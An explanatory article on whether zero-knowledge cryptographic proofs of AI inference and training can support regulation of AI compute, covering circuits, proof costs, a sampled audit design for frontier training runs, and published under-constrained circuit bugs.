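# Can cryptographic proofs of AI inference and training be trusted for governing AI compute?

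## What a cryptographic proof of a computation is, and what AI regulators would use it for

A cryptographic proof of a computation is a piece of data that one party can use to convince another that a program, run on certain inputs, gave a certain output. The second party does not have to rerun the program. Cryptographers worked out the idea in the 1980s. Over the past decade, engineers have turned it into working software, mostly for blockchains, where such proofs support private payments and let a network check large batches of transactions with little computation. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing beyond the fact that the claim is true.

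Some researchers now propose that AI developers use these proofs to show governments which model they ran, how they trained it, or how much computing power the training took, while keeping the model itself private. How far a regulator could trust such a proof depends on the parts of the proof system, and a very small example contains most of them.

### A neuron with secret weights

An artificial neuron, the building block of a neural network, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 5 outputs 3 × 4 + (−2) × 5 = 2. (Most neurons then apply another function to the sum, but the most common one leaves positive numbers unchanged.) Suppose the company that owns this neuron wants to convince a regulator that the output is 2 while keeping the weights secret. The company is the *prover*, which makes a claim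 and supplies a proof of it. The *verifier*, usually a program, checks the proof.

The company first publishes a *commitment* c to the weights. It computes c by feeding the two weights and a random number r into a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string. A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the company cannot later claim c came from other weights. Here it should also be hiding, meaning that c does not reveal the weights. Hiding requires the random number because, without it, the regulator could hash every pair of small whole numbers until one matched c.

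Next comes the *circuit*, which is the computation rewritten as equations, or constraints, that a valid run must satisfy. With w₁ and w₂ for the weights and y for the claimed output, four are enough:

- a = w₁ × 4
- b = w₂ × 5
- a + b = y
- hash(w₁, w₂, r) = c

The inputs, the output and c are public. The weights, r and the intermediate results 12 and −10 form the *witness*, the private values the prover puts into the circuit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the general form as C(x, w) = y, meaning that for a public input x and a public output y, the prover knows a witness w for which the circuit C outputs y.

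The equation with the hash ties the proof to the weights the company committed to. Other weights, such as 8 and −6 or −2 and 2, also give 2 on these inputs. Without the commitment, the company would have proved only that some weights produce a 2.

A proof system should be *complete*, meaning that an honest company with the real weights always gets its proof accepted, and *sound*, meaning that a false claim, such as that the output is 100, has only a negligible chance of passing the verifier. Proofs about commitments need a slightly stronger property, *knowledge soundness*, which requires the prover to know a witness. This is because a hash function maps unlimited possible inputs to a limited set of strings, so other weights that match c and give 100 may well exist. A prover would have to know such weights to use them in a proof, and nobody can find them.

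The system should also be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the claim. The claim itself can still reveal something about the witness. The regulator learns that 4w₁ + 5w₂ = 2, and if the company also proves that the output for inputs 1 and 0 is 3, the regulator learns that the first weight is 3.

The "negligible" chance that a cheating prover succeeds can be calculated. In many proof systems, the prover encodes all its values as a polynomial, commits to it, and then answers queries about its value at a few points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million (2^20) and the verifier picks a point at random from 2^128 possibilities, a cheating prover passes that check with probability at most 2^20 / 2^128, or 2^−108. This bound holds only if the prover commits before it learns the point.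 When the prover and verifier can exchange messages, the verifier waits for the commitment before sending the point. The *Fiat-Shamir transform* makes this exchange unnecessary by replacing the verifier's random choice with a hash of all the messages so far. A *SNARK* is a short proof that anyone can check in this way.

### Four layers

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security flaws in SNARKs, divide a working system into four layers.

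The *circuit* layer holds the equations, which a developer writes by hand or in a special-purpose language. This is less natural than ordinary programming. Circuits do arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, so they must represent negative numbers as positive ones. With a toy prime of 97, the weight −2 becomes 95. To compute 12 + (−2 × 5), the circuit multiplies 95 × 5 = 475, which wraps to 87, and adds 12 + 87 = 99, which wraps to 2, the right answer. Even simple tests need workarounds. To check that a number X is not zero, the developer has the prover supply another number H and adds the constraint X × H = 1, which no H can satisfy when X is zero. The prover fills in all such values itself, and only the constraints limit what it can enter. A developer can instead use a *zkVM*, a proof system for a general processor. Its circuit describes how the processor fetches and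 executes instructions, so the developer can write an ordinary program.

The *frontend* is a compiler that turns the developer's equations into the algebraic form that the proof system accepts. One common form allows at most one multiplication of unknowns per constraint. The frontend usually calculates the witness too. For example, given 3, −2, 4 and 5, it fills in 12 and −10.

The *backend* is the proof system itself, with one routine that prepares keys, one that makes proofs and one that checks them. Some backends need a secret random value during preparation. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs, so the participants must destroy it. Other backends need no secret, but their proofs take longer to check.

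The *integration* layer is all the code around the proof system. In the example, this includes the regulator's program, which receives the proof, looks up the commitment on file for that neuron and acts on the verification result. If the program accepts whatever commitment arrives with the proof, the company can make a new commitment to the weights 8 and −6 and prove statements about those weights instead of the registered ones. The program can prevent this by comparing the commitment it receives with the registered one before checking anything else.

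### Two senses of "sound"

Chaliasos and colleagues complain that many people think of SNARKs as "just math". The mathematics does give a firm result. The theorem is roughly that if the prover has limited computing power, and certain problems are too hard for it, then anyone who produces an accepted proof knows a witness that satisfies the circuit. For proofs that use the Fiat-Shamir transform, cryptographers usually also assume that the hash function behaves like a source of perfectly random answers. Such assumptions can become less safe over time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

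Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the circuit that the developer wrote, which may differ from the one the developer meant to write. Suppose the software correctly calculates b as −10, but the developer forgets to include the equation b = w₂ × 5 in the circuit. Honest runs would reveal no error. But a dishonest company could keep its real weights, so that the commitment still matches, enter 88 for b, and prove that the neuron's output is 100, since 12 + 88 = 100 and no equation ties b to the second weight. The verifier would accept the proof even though the claim is false. The theorem would still be true, because the company does know values that satisfy the circuit. Adding the missing equation fixes the problem. Cryptographers call a circuit with such a gap *under-constrained*. The gap is one kind of *soundness bug*, a mistake in design or code that lets a false claim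 pass verification.

So a protocol's soundness theorem can hold while a deployed system built on the protocol is unsound. A deployed system is sound only if no false claim gets past the circuit, compiler, verifier and surrounding code, in the versions that the regulator runs. A regulator needs the deployed system to be sound, and a theorem about the protocol cannot guarantee that alone. Chaliasos and colleagues gathered 141 published vulnerabilities, spread over all four layers, and most of them broke soundness.

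### What a regulator would want to check

Existing law relies most on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be among the most capable models. Its provider has extra duties, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can amend the threshold, but the figure was unchanged in its text of *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

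Providers count their own compute. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the compute, and their annex accepts any method if the result is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

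The annex offers two formulas. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 10^23 operations if the chips averaged 50% of their peak. The other formula, for standard dense large language models, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion training tokens.

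A circuit for proving "total training compute" would have to follow the Commission's rules on what counts. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It does not count compute for safety evaluations, failed experiments, or training a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies above the same threshold (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Act counts later fine-tuning toward the total, according to the Future of Privacy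 Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that the EU threshold and the revoked American one both rely on self-reporting, because there is no technical way to check a claim about a training run. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an investigator who doubts a compute figure still has to work from the provider's own records.

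A regulator would also want to know that the deployed model is the one that was examined. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues compare AI audits with financial ones. Investors read the same balance sheet that the accountant certified, but the public sees only an AI model's answers, so a company that secretly swaps the certified model for another is hard to catch. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory test and change their performance for it, which Scaramuzza and colleagues note came to light in 2015. Under the scheme of Garg and colleagues, each answer would come with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and a separate proof would tie those weights to their training data.

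Proofs about the *training procedure* require the developer to commit to more information. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish, before training starts, a single hash covering the model's architecture, initial weights and dataset. They hash the weights and the data using a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets the developer later show that a batch of data belonged to the committed set without revealing the rest. The developer could then prove that the run followed the committed procedure, or that the data passed a required filter. Garg and colleagues give the example of proving that a face-recognition dataset has enough demographic variety.

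Finally, regulators could use proofs to check evaluation results. Developers can now publish test scores with no outside check, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such self-reported scores as easy to obtain but worth very little confidence on their own. A circuit could compute the score from the committed weights, the test questions and the scoring rule, so that the developer cannot inflate it.

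### Showing compliance without handing over the model

Developers have reason to prefer cryptographic proofs where these can replace direct access to a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the European Commission examines general-purpose models, the Commission may ask for source code, weights, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off any logging that would track what the examiners do. Outside experts must promise confidentiality, but each new person with access is another way a valuable model could leak. A proof would not replace such an examination, since testing a model for dangerous abilities requires using it. It could settle narrower questions, such as whether the model on the company's servers is the registered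 one, without the company handing over the weights.

Garg and colleagues also point out that the company under audit pays its auditors, and that an auditor who wants to confirm an answer has to store the model and run it again. Anyone can check a proof, so the public would not have to rely on one firm's honesty. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The argument for secrecy is even stronger between rival states, because neither would let the other's inspectors copy its best model.

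In an ordinary proof system, the weights stay secret but the circuit is public, because the verifier has to know which equations it is checking. The regulator in the example never learns 3 or −2, but it can see that there are two weights. For a large model, the circuit would reveal the number and size of the layers and how they connect, which developers also keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this objection to zero-knowledge SNARKs, along with their enormous overhead as of early 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a zkVM can keep the architecture secret too. The public circuit would describe only a general processor, and the architecture would be a private input with its own commitment, like the weights. They have not yet built the system and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

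## How inference and training are turned into provable statements

A proof for a large language model follows the same steps as the proof for the neuron with secret weights, but it must cover billions of weights and every intermediate result of a *forward pass*, which is one run of the input through all the model's layers. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Inference is easier to prove than training, and researchers tackled it first.

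### A proof of inference, step by step

The provider starts by committing to the weights. Some systems hash them in a Merkle tree. Others multiply each weight by its own fixed point on an elliptic curve and add up the results. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The provider commits once per model and can reuse the commitment in every later proof.

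The next step is *quantisation*. AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent, while circuits need whole numbers. So the provider multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.2 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440, in units of one ten-thousandth, and it must be converted back to hundredths before the next layer can use it. The prover therefore supplies a quotient of 44 and a remainder of 40, and the circuit checks that 44 × 100 + 40 = 4,440 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. The proof covers this integer copy of the model, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the floating-point original.

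Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix of activations by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 34 billion multiplications, far too many to give each its own constraint. Most large-model provers instead use the *sumcheck* protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 7 and claims that they add up to 15. It sends the subtotals of the two halves, 4 and 11, and the verifier checks that they add up to 15. The verifier then picks a random number, say 3, and the prover uses it to blend the second half into the first: 3 + 3 × (4 − 3) = 6 and 1 + 3 × (7 − 1) = 19. The prover sends 6 and 19, and the verifier checks that their sum equals the subtotals blended in the same way, 4 + 3 × (11 − 4) = 25. The verifier picks another random number, say 5,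 and blends 6 and 19 into a single value, 6 + 5 × (19 − 6) = 71. The prover then opens its commitment to show that the committed numbers, blended with 3 and 5, give 71.

A prover who claimed a total of 16 would have to send a false subtotal, such as 12 in place of 11. The blend would then come to 28, and the prover would have to defend a false total in each later round until a check against the commitment exposed it. The prover could escape detection only if the verifier happened to pick the one number at which the true and false blends agree. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For a matrix product, the verifier first asks for one random combination of all the output entries. This leaves a single sum, which has 4,096 terms in the example above. The prover's work grows only with the size of the matrices.

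Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a neural network also contains *activation functions* and other steps that are neither. For these, the prover and verifier agree in advance on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. A function of one 16-bit number needs a table of 65,536 rows, but an operation on two 64-bit numbers would need 2^128 rows. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the input into short chunks and combines the results of small tables. This works well for the most common activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because the sign bit alone determines whether a number is replaced.

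They also shrink some tables by dividing the input of an activation function by four. This changes the function's output by up to 55 units on a fixed-point scale of 128, which they consider acceptable for most tasks, but the proof then covers the altered model. A lookup also proves only that a pair is in the table, so a wrong result can pass if the table is faulty or the circuit fails to tie a value to it.

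Finally, the prover shows that each layer's output is the next layer's input and applies the Fiat-Shamir transform. The verifier compares the weight commitment with the registered one and replays the checks. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work in parallel, with about 6.9 kilobytes of proof per layer. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and 2.36 seconds to check it.

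### What a proof of inference costs

The table shows how the field has developed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected most of the figures in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The ezkl and Jolt Atlas figures come from Benno and colleagues, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the ZKML figure. Several systems use GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as their test case. A *token* is a word or a piece of a word.

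| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million | about 1 hour | not stated |
| ezkl | nanoGPT, 0.25 million | 237 s, plus 404 s to make keys | not stated |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s | server processor |
| Jolt Atlas (2026) | GPT-2, 125 million | 38 s | laptop |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 s per generated token | server processor |
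| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | one H100 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they differ in hardware, security level and length of text. Jolt Atlas took 14 seconds on nanoGPT, a tiny model, while ezkl took 237 seconds on the same model.

What a system proves matters as much as its speed. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an extrapolation from zkLLM that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. The estimate assumes a new forward pass and a new commitment for every token, but a provider has to commit to the weights only once, and DeepProve and zkAgent prove the whole generated text together.

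The company Attestable reported on its blog that its proof for Google's Gemma 4, by far the largest model in the table, takes 0.019 seconds per token. zkLLM takes about 0.39 seconds per token on a model less than half the size, though on an older chip. Plain generation on an H100 would probably be only a few times faster than Attestable's proof. Attestable's result is so far out of line with the others that a regulator would want to know exactly which computation the proof covers before relying on it.

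For the rest, proving remains thousands of times slower than inference. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. An A100 can do these in well under a second, so zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds is a few thousand times slower. Benno and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose SNARKs much higher, at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

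Xia and colleagues trace the proving overhead to several causes. Many proof systems work with numbers about 256 bits wide, and a chip built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic needs many operations to multiply two of them. The witness is also much larger than the model, and the prover has to commit to most of it. In their measurements, the time to open the weight commitments hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens, so longer texts reduce that part of the overhead per token.

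### Proofs of training

A training step begins with a forward pass. A *backward pass* then works back through the layers to calculate how the model's error depends on each weight, and an optimiser adjusts the weights accordingly. A complete proof of training has to cover all three parts of every step, and a run may have 100,000 steps.

VeriLoRA (2026) comes closest to the size of modern models, but only for fine-tuning. It proves a step of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one step took about 250 seconds on an A100, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning at this size fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory but not on one with 40.

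Proofs that cover the training of all the weights exist only for much smaller networks. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved the forward and backward passes of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second per update, by merging the proofs of similar operations across layers and steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which handles a version of the image-recognition network VGG-11, also with 10 million parameters. Kaizen needed 22 minutes per step with 16 images in each batch (Liang and colleagues quote a later figure of 882 seconds). But it folds each step's proof into the next, so the final proof takes up 1.36 megabytes and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training lasted. By comparison, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling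 Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training a VGG-11 step and auditing it by running it again took 6 seconds.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove the result of training instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed before the questions arrive, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, regardless of how long the training run was. This figure is the sum of separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof may take longer. The method suits a regulator who wants to check evaluation results, but it does not show how much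 compute the training took or which data it used.

### A design for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only a random sample of a training run. Their design covers *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. Each check relies on the developer committing to the relevant numbers before the auditor chooses what to examine.

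After the developer publishes its hash of the architecture, initial weights and dataset, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer must then run one full training step on them and prove that the step followed the committed description. This shows that the description matches software that runs on the developer's machines.

At every training step, the chips hash six blocks of intermediate results in each layer, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain. For a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step.

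All these hashes come from the developer, who could make up a consistent set for a run that never happened. So the auditor also attaches a device that hashes the traffic on the cables between the servers, and the developer's commitments have to agree with this independent record. Using network cards with signed firmware instead of this device is cheaper but protects less against an attacker who can tamper with the cards.

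The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training begins. Once the chain for a stretch of training is complete, the auditor signs its end so that the developer can no longer change it. The auditor then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer reloads the stored weights for a chosen step and reruns it. Keeping the weights for 100 steps would take 81 terabytes at Llama 3.1's scale.

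Suppose the seed selects the entry in row 7 and column 12 of a layer's output. The developer gives the zkVM row 7 of the inputs, column 12 of the weights and the output value, with Merkle paths to show that they belong to the committed blocks. The zkVM recomputes that entry and checks it against the developer's value. If the layer's output went to another server, the same value must also appear at the right place in the recorded traffic. The auditor sees a proof that the numbers agree, but not the numbers themselves.

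The recomputation has to reproduce the chip's rounding. Earlier systems avoid this by proving an integer copy of the computation, but the aim here is to show what the hardware did. Rounding also rules out sumcheck in its usual form, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 10 + 0.8 rounds to 11. A shortcut that adds in a different order from the chip could reject honest results.

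The zkVM would therefore have eight special circuits for the operations it needs most. To check a multiplication, the circuit splits each floating-point number into three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits) and checks that they follow the standard rounding rules. The costs below are estimates.

| Circuit | What it checks | Constraints per use |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | matrix products | about 90 |
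| Table of all 65,536 16-bit inputs | activation functions | about 15 |
| Merkle path | that a value belongs to a committed block | about 1,500 |
| Exponential | attention weights, training error | about 250 |
| Square root | normalisation, weight updates | about 200 |
| Division | normalisation, weight updates | about 200 |
| Logarithm | training error | about 250 |
| SHA-256 hash | recorded network traffic | about 7,500 |

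### What random checks can catch

Multiplications and additions account for over 99% of the constraints. If the zkVM checked every entry of every matrix product in one Llama 3.1 training step, it would need about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. At an assumed combined speed of a billion constraints per second on 1,024 chips, that would take about 174 years. Using random samples would reduce the total to 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, which would take about seven hours.

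For most matrix products, the design samples 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 sampled entries are correct, and the error goes undetected, is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

The protection weakens quickly for smaller errors. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, the error goes undetected with probability 0.999^4605, about 1%, and if one in ten thousand is wrong, it goes undetected 63% of the time. An auditor can take more samples, with proportionally more work. With 46,052 samples, the chance of missing an error in one entry per thousand falls back to 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open question how small a deviation could still be useful to a cheating developer.

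Steps also have to be sampled. Even with sampled entries, a full proof of one step would cost about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion. The suggested budget includes only ten such proofs. If a developer departed from the procedure in 1% of steps, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of the ten proofs would cover one of those steps. The budget therefore also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers and 100 of chains of six layers. The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

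Checking a compute threshold should take less effort, because a developer hiding compute has to hide a lot of it. The proof of each checked step would include a running total of operations and show that the total stays below the declared maximum. If the developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use examples missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 1/2^7 chance, under 1%, of all missing them. Extra steps would show up in the recorded traffic, and a model with larger layers than declared would not fit the shape of the committed Merkle tree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

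### Whether the design is feasible

The largest overhead would be slower training. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, so the rounding changes from run to run. The developer has to fix the order so that a repeated step gives exactly the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on eight H100 chips with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192.

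Hashing adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%, which brings the estimated total training overhead to about 2 to 10% at the scale of Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Only the overhead of fixing the order was measured, on a model with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. The hashing estimate assumes better software than the current version, which adds 1.6 to 3.3% and would bring the total to about 3 to 12%. Large runs also split single matrix products across the chips in a server, and the existing ways to fix the order for that traffic lose 64 to 89% of its bandwidth. The proposed remedy is new software for this one operation.

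These numbers are far lower than the estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, because the two describe different kinds of proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite that paper for a training overhead of about 5 × 10^5, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one, and for the loss of architecture confidentiality, which their zkVM is meant to avoid. The higher estimate is for existing proofs, which cover the whole computation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that such proofs are out of reach for a frontier run. Their own method has a lower overhead because it checks only a tiny share of the work. In return, the auditor accepts that small deviations may go undetected and has to trust the device on the network cables.

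The new approach depends on solving thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues single out three: a fast way to run the backward pass of attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) in a fixed order, a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers it carries, and a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation in the backward pass. They call the last the riskiest because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

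In one passage they write that such a proof "has never been demonstrated" for a million parameters or more, which is wrong as worded. Kaizen and zkDL both proved backpropagation for networks with 10 million parameters, and the paper itself mentions zkDL's training proofs. The paper's narrower claim elsewhere, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, is consistent with the published systems. Kaizen and zkDL used integers and did not have to reproduce a chip's rounding, so they do not show whether the special circuits will work. The first target is a language model of one million parameters whose proven gradients match the chip's results bit for bit. The estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on reaching this target and on coordinated progress on the other problems.

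## Circuits that leave out a check

A circuit has to rule out every wrong value that a prover could enter. Most published flaws in proof systems are circuits that fail to do this, which are called under-constrained. The neuron's circuit would be under-constrained without the equation b = w₂ × 5. At least one such flaw was found in software that auditors had already reviewed.

### Why ordinary tests miss the gap

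Suppose a circuit has to show that y is the square root of 9. Computing the root with constraints takes a lot of work, so the prover's software computes it in the usual way and enters the result, and the circuit only checks that y × y = 9. But circuit arithmetic wraps around at a prime. With a toy prime of 97, the value 94, which stands for −3, also passes, since 94 × 94 = 8,836 = 91 × 97 + 9. The developer has to add a constraint that y is at most 48, which excludes the numbers that stand for negatives.

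As with the neuron, tests with honest software will not reveal the missing check, because the software always enters 3. A tester has to tamper with the prover so that it enters wrong values. Even then, the gap is easy to miss, because only one of the 96 wrong values passes here, and the primes in real systems can have more than 70 digits, which leaves far more values to try.

In most programming, code that calculates the right answer is enough. In Circom, a widely used circuit language, the developer has to write the calculation and the constraints separately and keep them consistent (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026, *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification*). That paper, which Chaliasos co-wrote, is a follow-up to the 2024 survey. Chaliasos and colleagues had compared such languages to assembly code and early C, because these circuit languages lack basic types that would stop a programmer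 from using a number of the wrong size.

The most common gap lets the circuit accept several answers for the same input. A circuit can also accept only one answer, but the wrong one. For example, RISC-V, the instruction set that many zkVMs use, defines a result for division by zero. If a circuit forced a different result, a tool that only looked for inputs with two possible answers would miss the error. A flaw in Orchard, the largest private pool of the cryptocurrency Zcash, went unnoticed for years after release and could have allowed counterfeiting.

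### What the public record contains

For the 2024 survey, Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, covering 2018 to 2024. Flaws specific to SNARKs appeared in 75 of the audit reports. Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the code of the proof systems, 13 in the surrounding application code and 6 in compilers. Soundness was broken by 124 of them and completeness by 14, while 3 could leak private information. Nearly all the circuit flaws, 95 of 99, were missing or insufficient constraints.

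The table lists the causes of the circuit flaws. Several of the examples adapt them to the neuron with secret weights.

| Cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 34 | the equations for an if-statement overlook a rare case |
| Missing constraints on inputs | 25 | a circuit for 8-bit weights accepts larger numbers |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 14 | the neuron's missing equation b = w₂ × 5 |
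| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 9 | a developer uses a sign test with a prime it does not suit |
| Errors in arithmetic that wraps round | 8 | a number has two valid binary forms |
| Bad circuit or protocol design | 4 | the commitment c is private when it should be public |
| Other programming errors | 3 | the code reads the wrong entry of a list |
| Incorrect custom constraint | 1 | an equation refers to the wrong row of a table |
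| Calculation outside the circuit | 1 | a value leaves the circuit and returns without its checks |

Wrap-around arithmetic can lead to mistakes when a circuit splits numbers into binary digits. With the prime 97 and seven digits, the circuit can write 2 as 0000010 or as 1100011, which is 99 and wraps to 2. The first form ends in 0 and the second in 1, so a prover could choose whether the circuit treats the number as even or odd.

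Missing input constraints often come from a misunderstanding between two developers. One leaves a range check out of a reusable circuit to save constraints, expecting whoever uses the circuit to add it, and the other assumes it is already there. In *Identifying common vulnerabilities in zkVMs*, the auditing firm Veridise describes a related mistake, similar to ones it has seen in clients' code. A payment circuit takes a private key and a public key as inputs but never checks that they belong together, so people can spend coins that are not theirs.

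The survey by Chaliasos and colleagues used only public reports and, from audits, only critical and high-impact findings, which probably raised the share of soundness bugs. Completeness bugs also tend to be noticed, because they make an honest prover's proof fail. Many reports included no working exploit, so some of the flaws may not have been usable in practice. The survey's table lists 94 circuit flaws that broke soundness, although its text gives 95. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed attack on a SNARK system, but Kolozyan and colleagues have since cited an exploit that drained about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a privacy service for blockchain payments.

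Later collections are larger. In February 2025 the auditing firm zkSecurity announced a public database of 89 circuit bugs, 22 of which it had reproduced with working scripts. Kolozyan and colleagues extended an earlier set of 29 flaws in Circom circuits to 70. The collections probably overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. They also omit the number of circuits that auditors found sound, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a new circuit is to have a flaw.

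### A division that accepted the wrong answer

A circuit that divides whole numbers, as in rescaling, has to check that divisor × quotient + remainder = dividend and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

Polygon's zkEVM, a system that proves that Ethereum programs ran correctly, had the second check but required the remainder to be smaller than the dividend instead of the divisor. Dividing 101 by 10 should give 10 with a remainder of 1. But 10 × 9 + 11 is also 101, and 11 is smaller than 101, so the circuit accepted a quotient of 9 and a remainder of 11. It would have accepted any quotient from 1 to 10 with a matching remainder, and nine of those ten answers are wrong. The auditing firm Zokyo, whose tutorials use this example, credits another firm, Spearbit, with finding the bug. The fix changed two lines so that the circuit compared the remainder with the divisor. Until then,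 a dishonest prover could have used a wrong division result to get a false update to the blockchain's records accepted.

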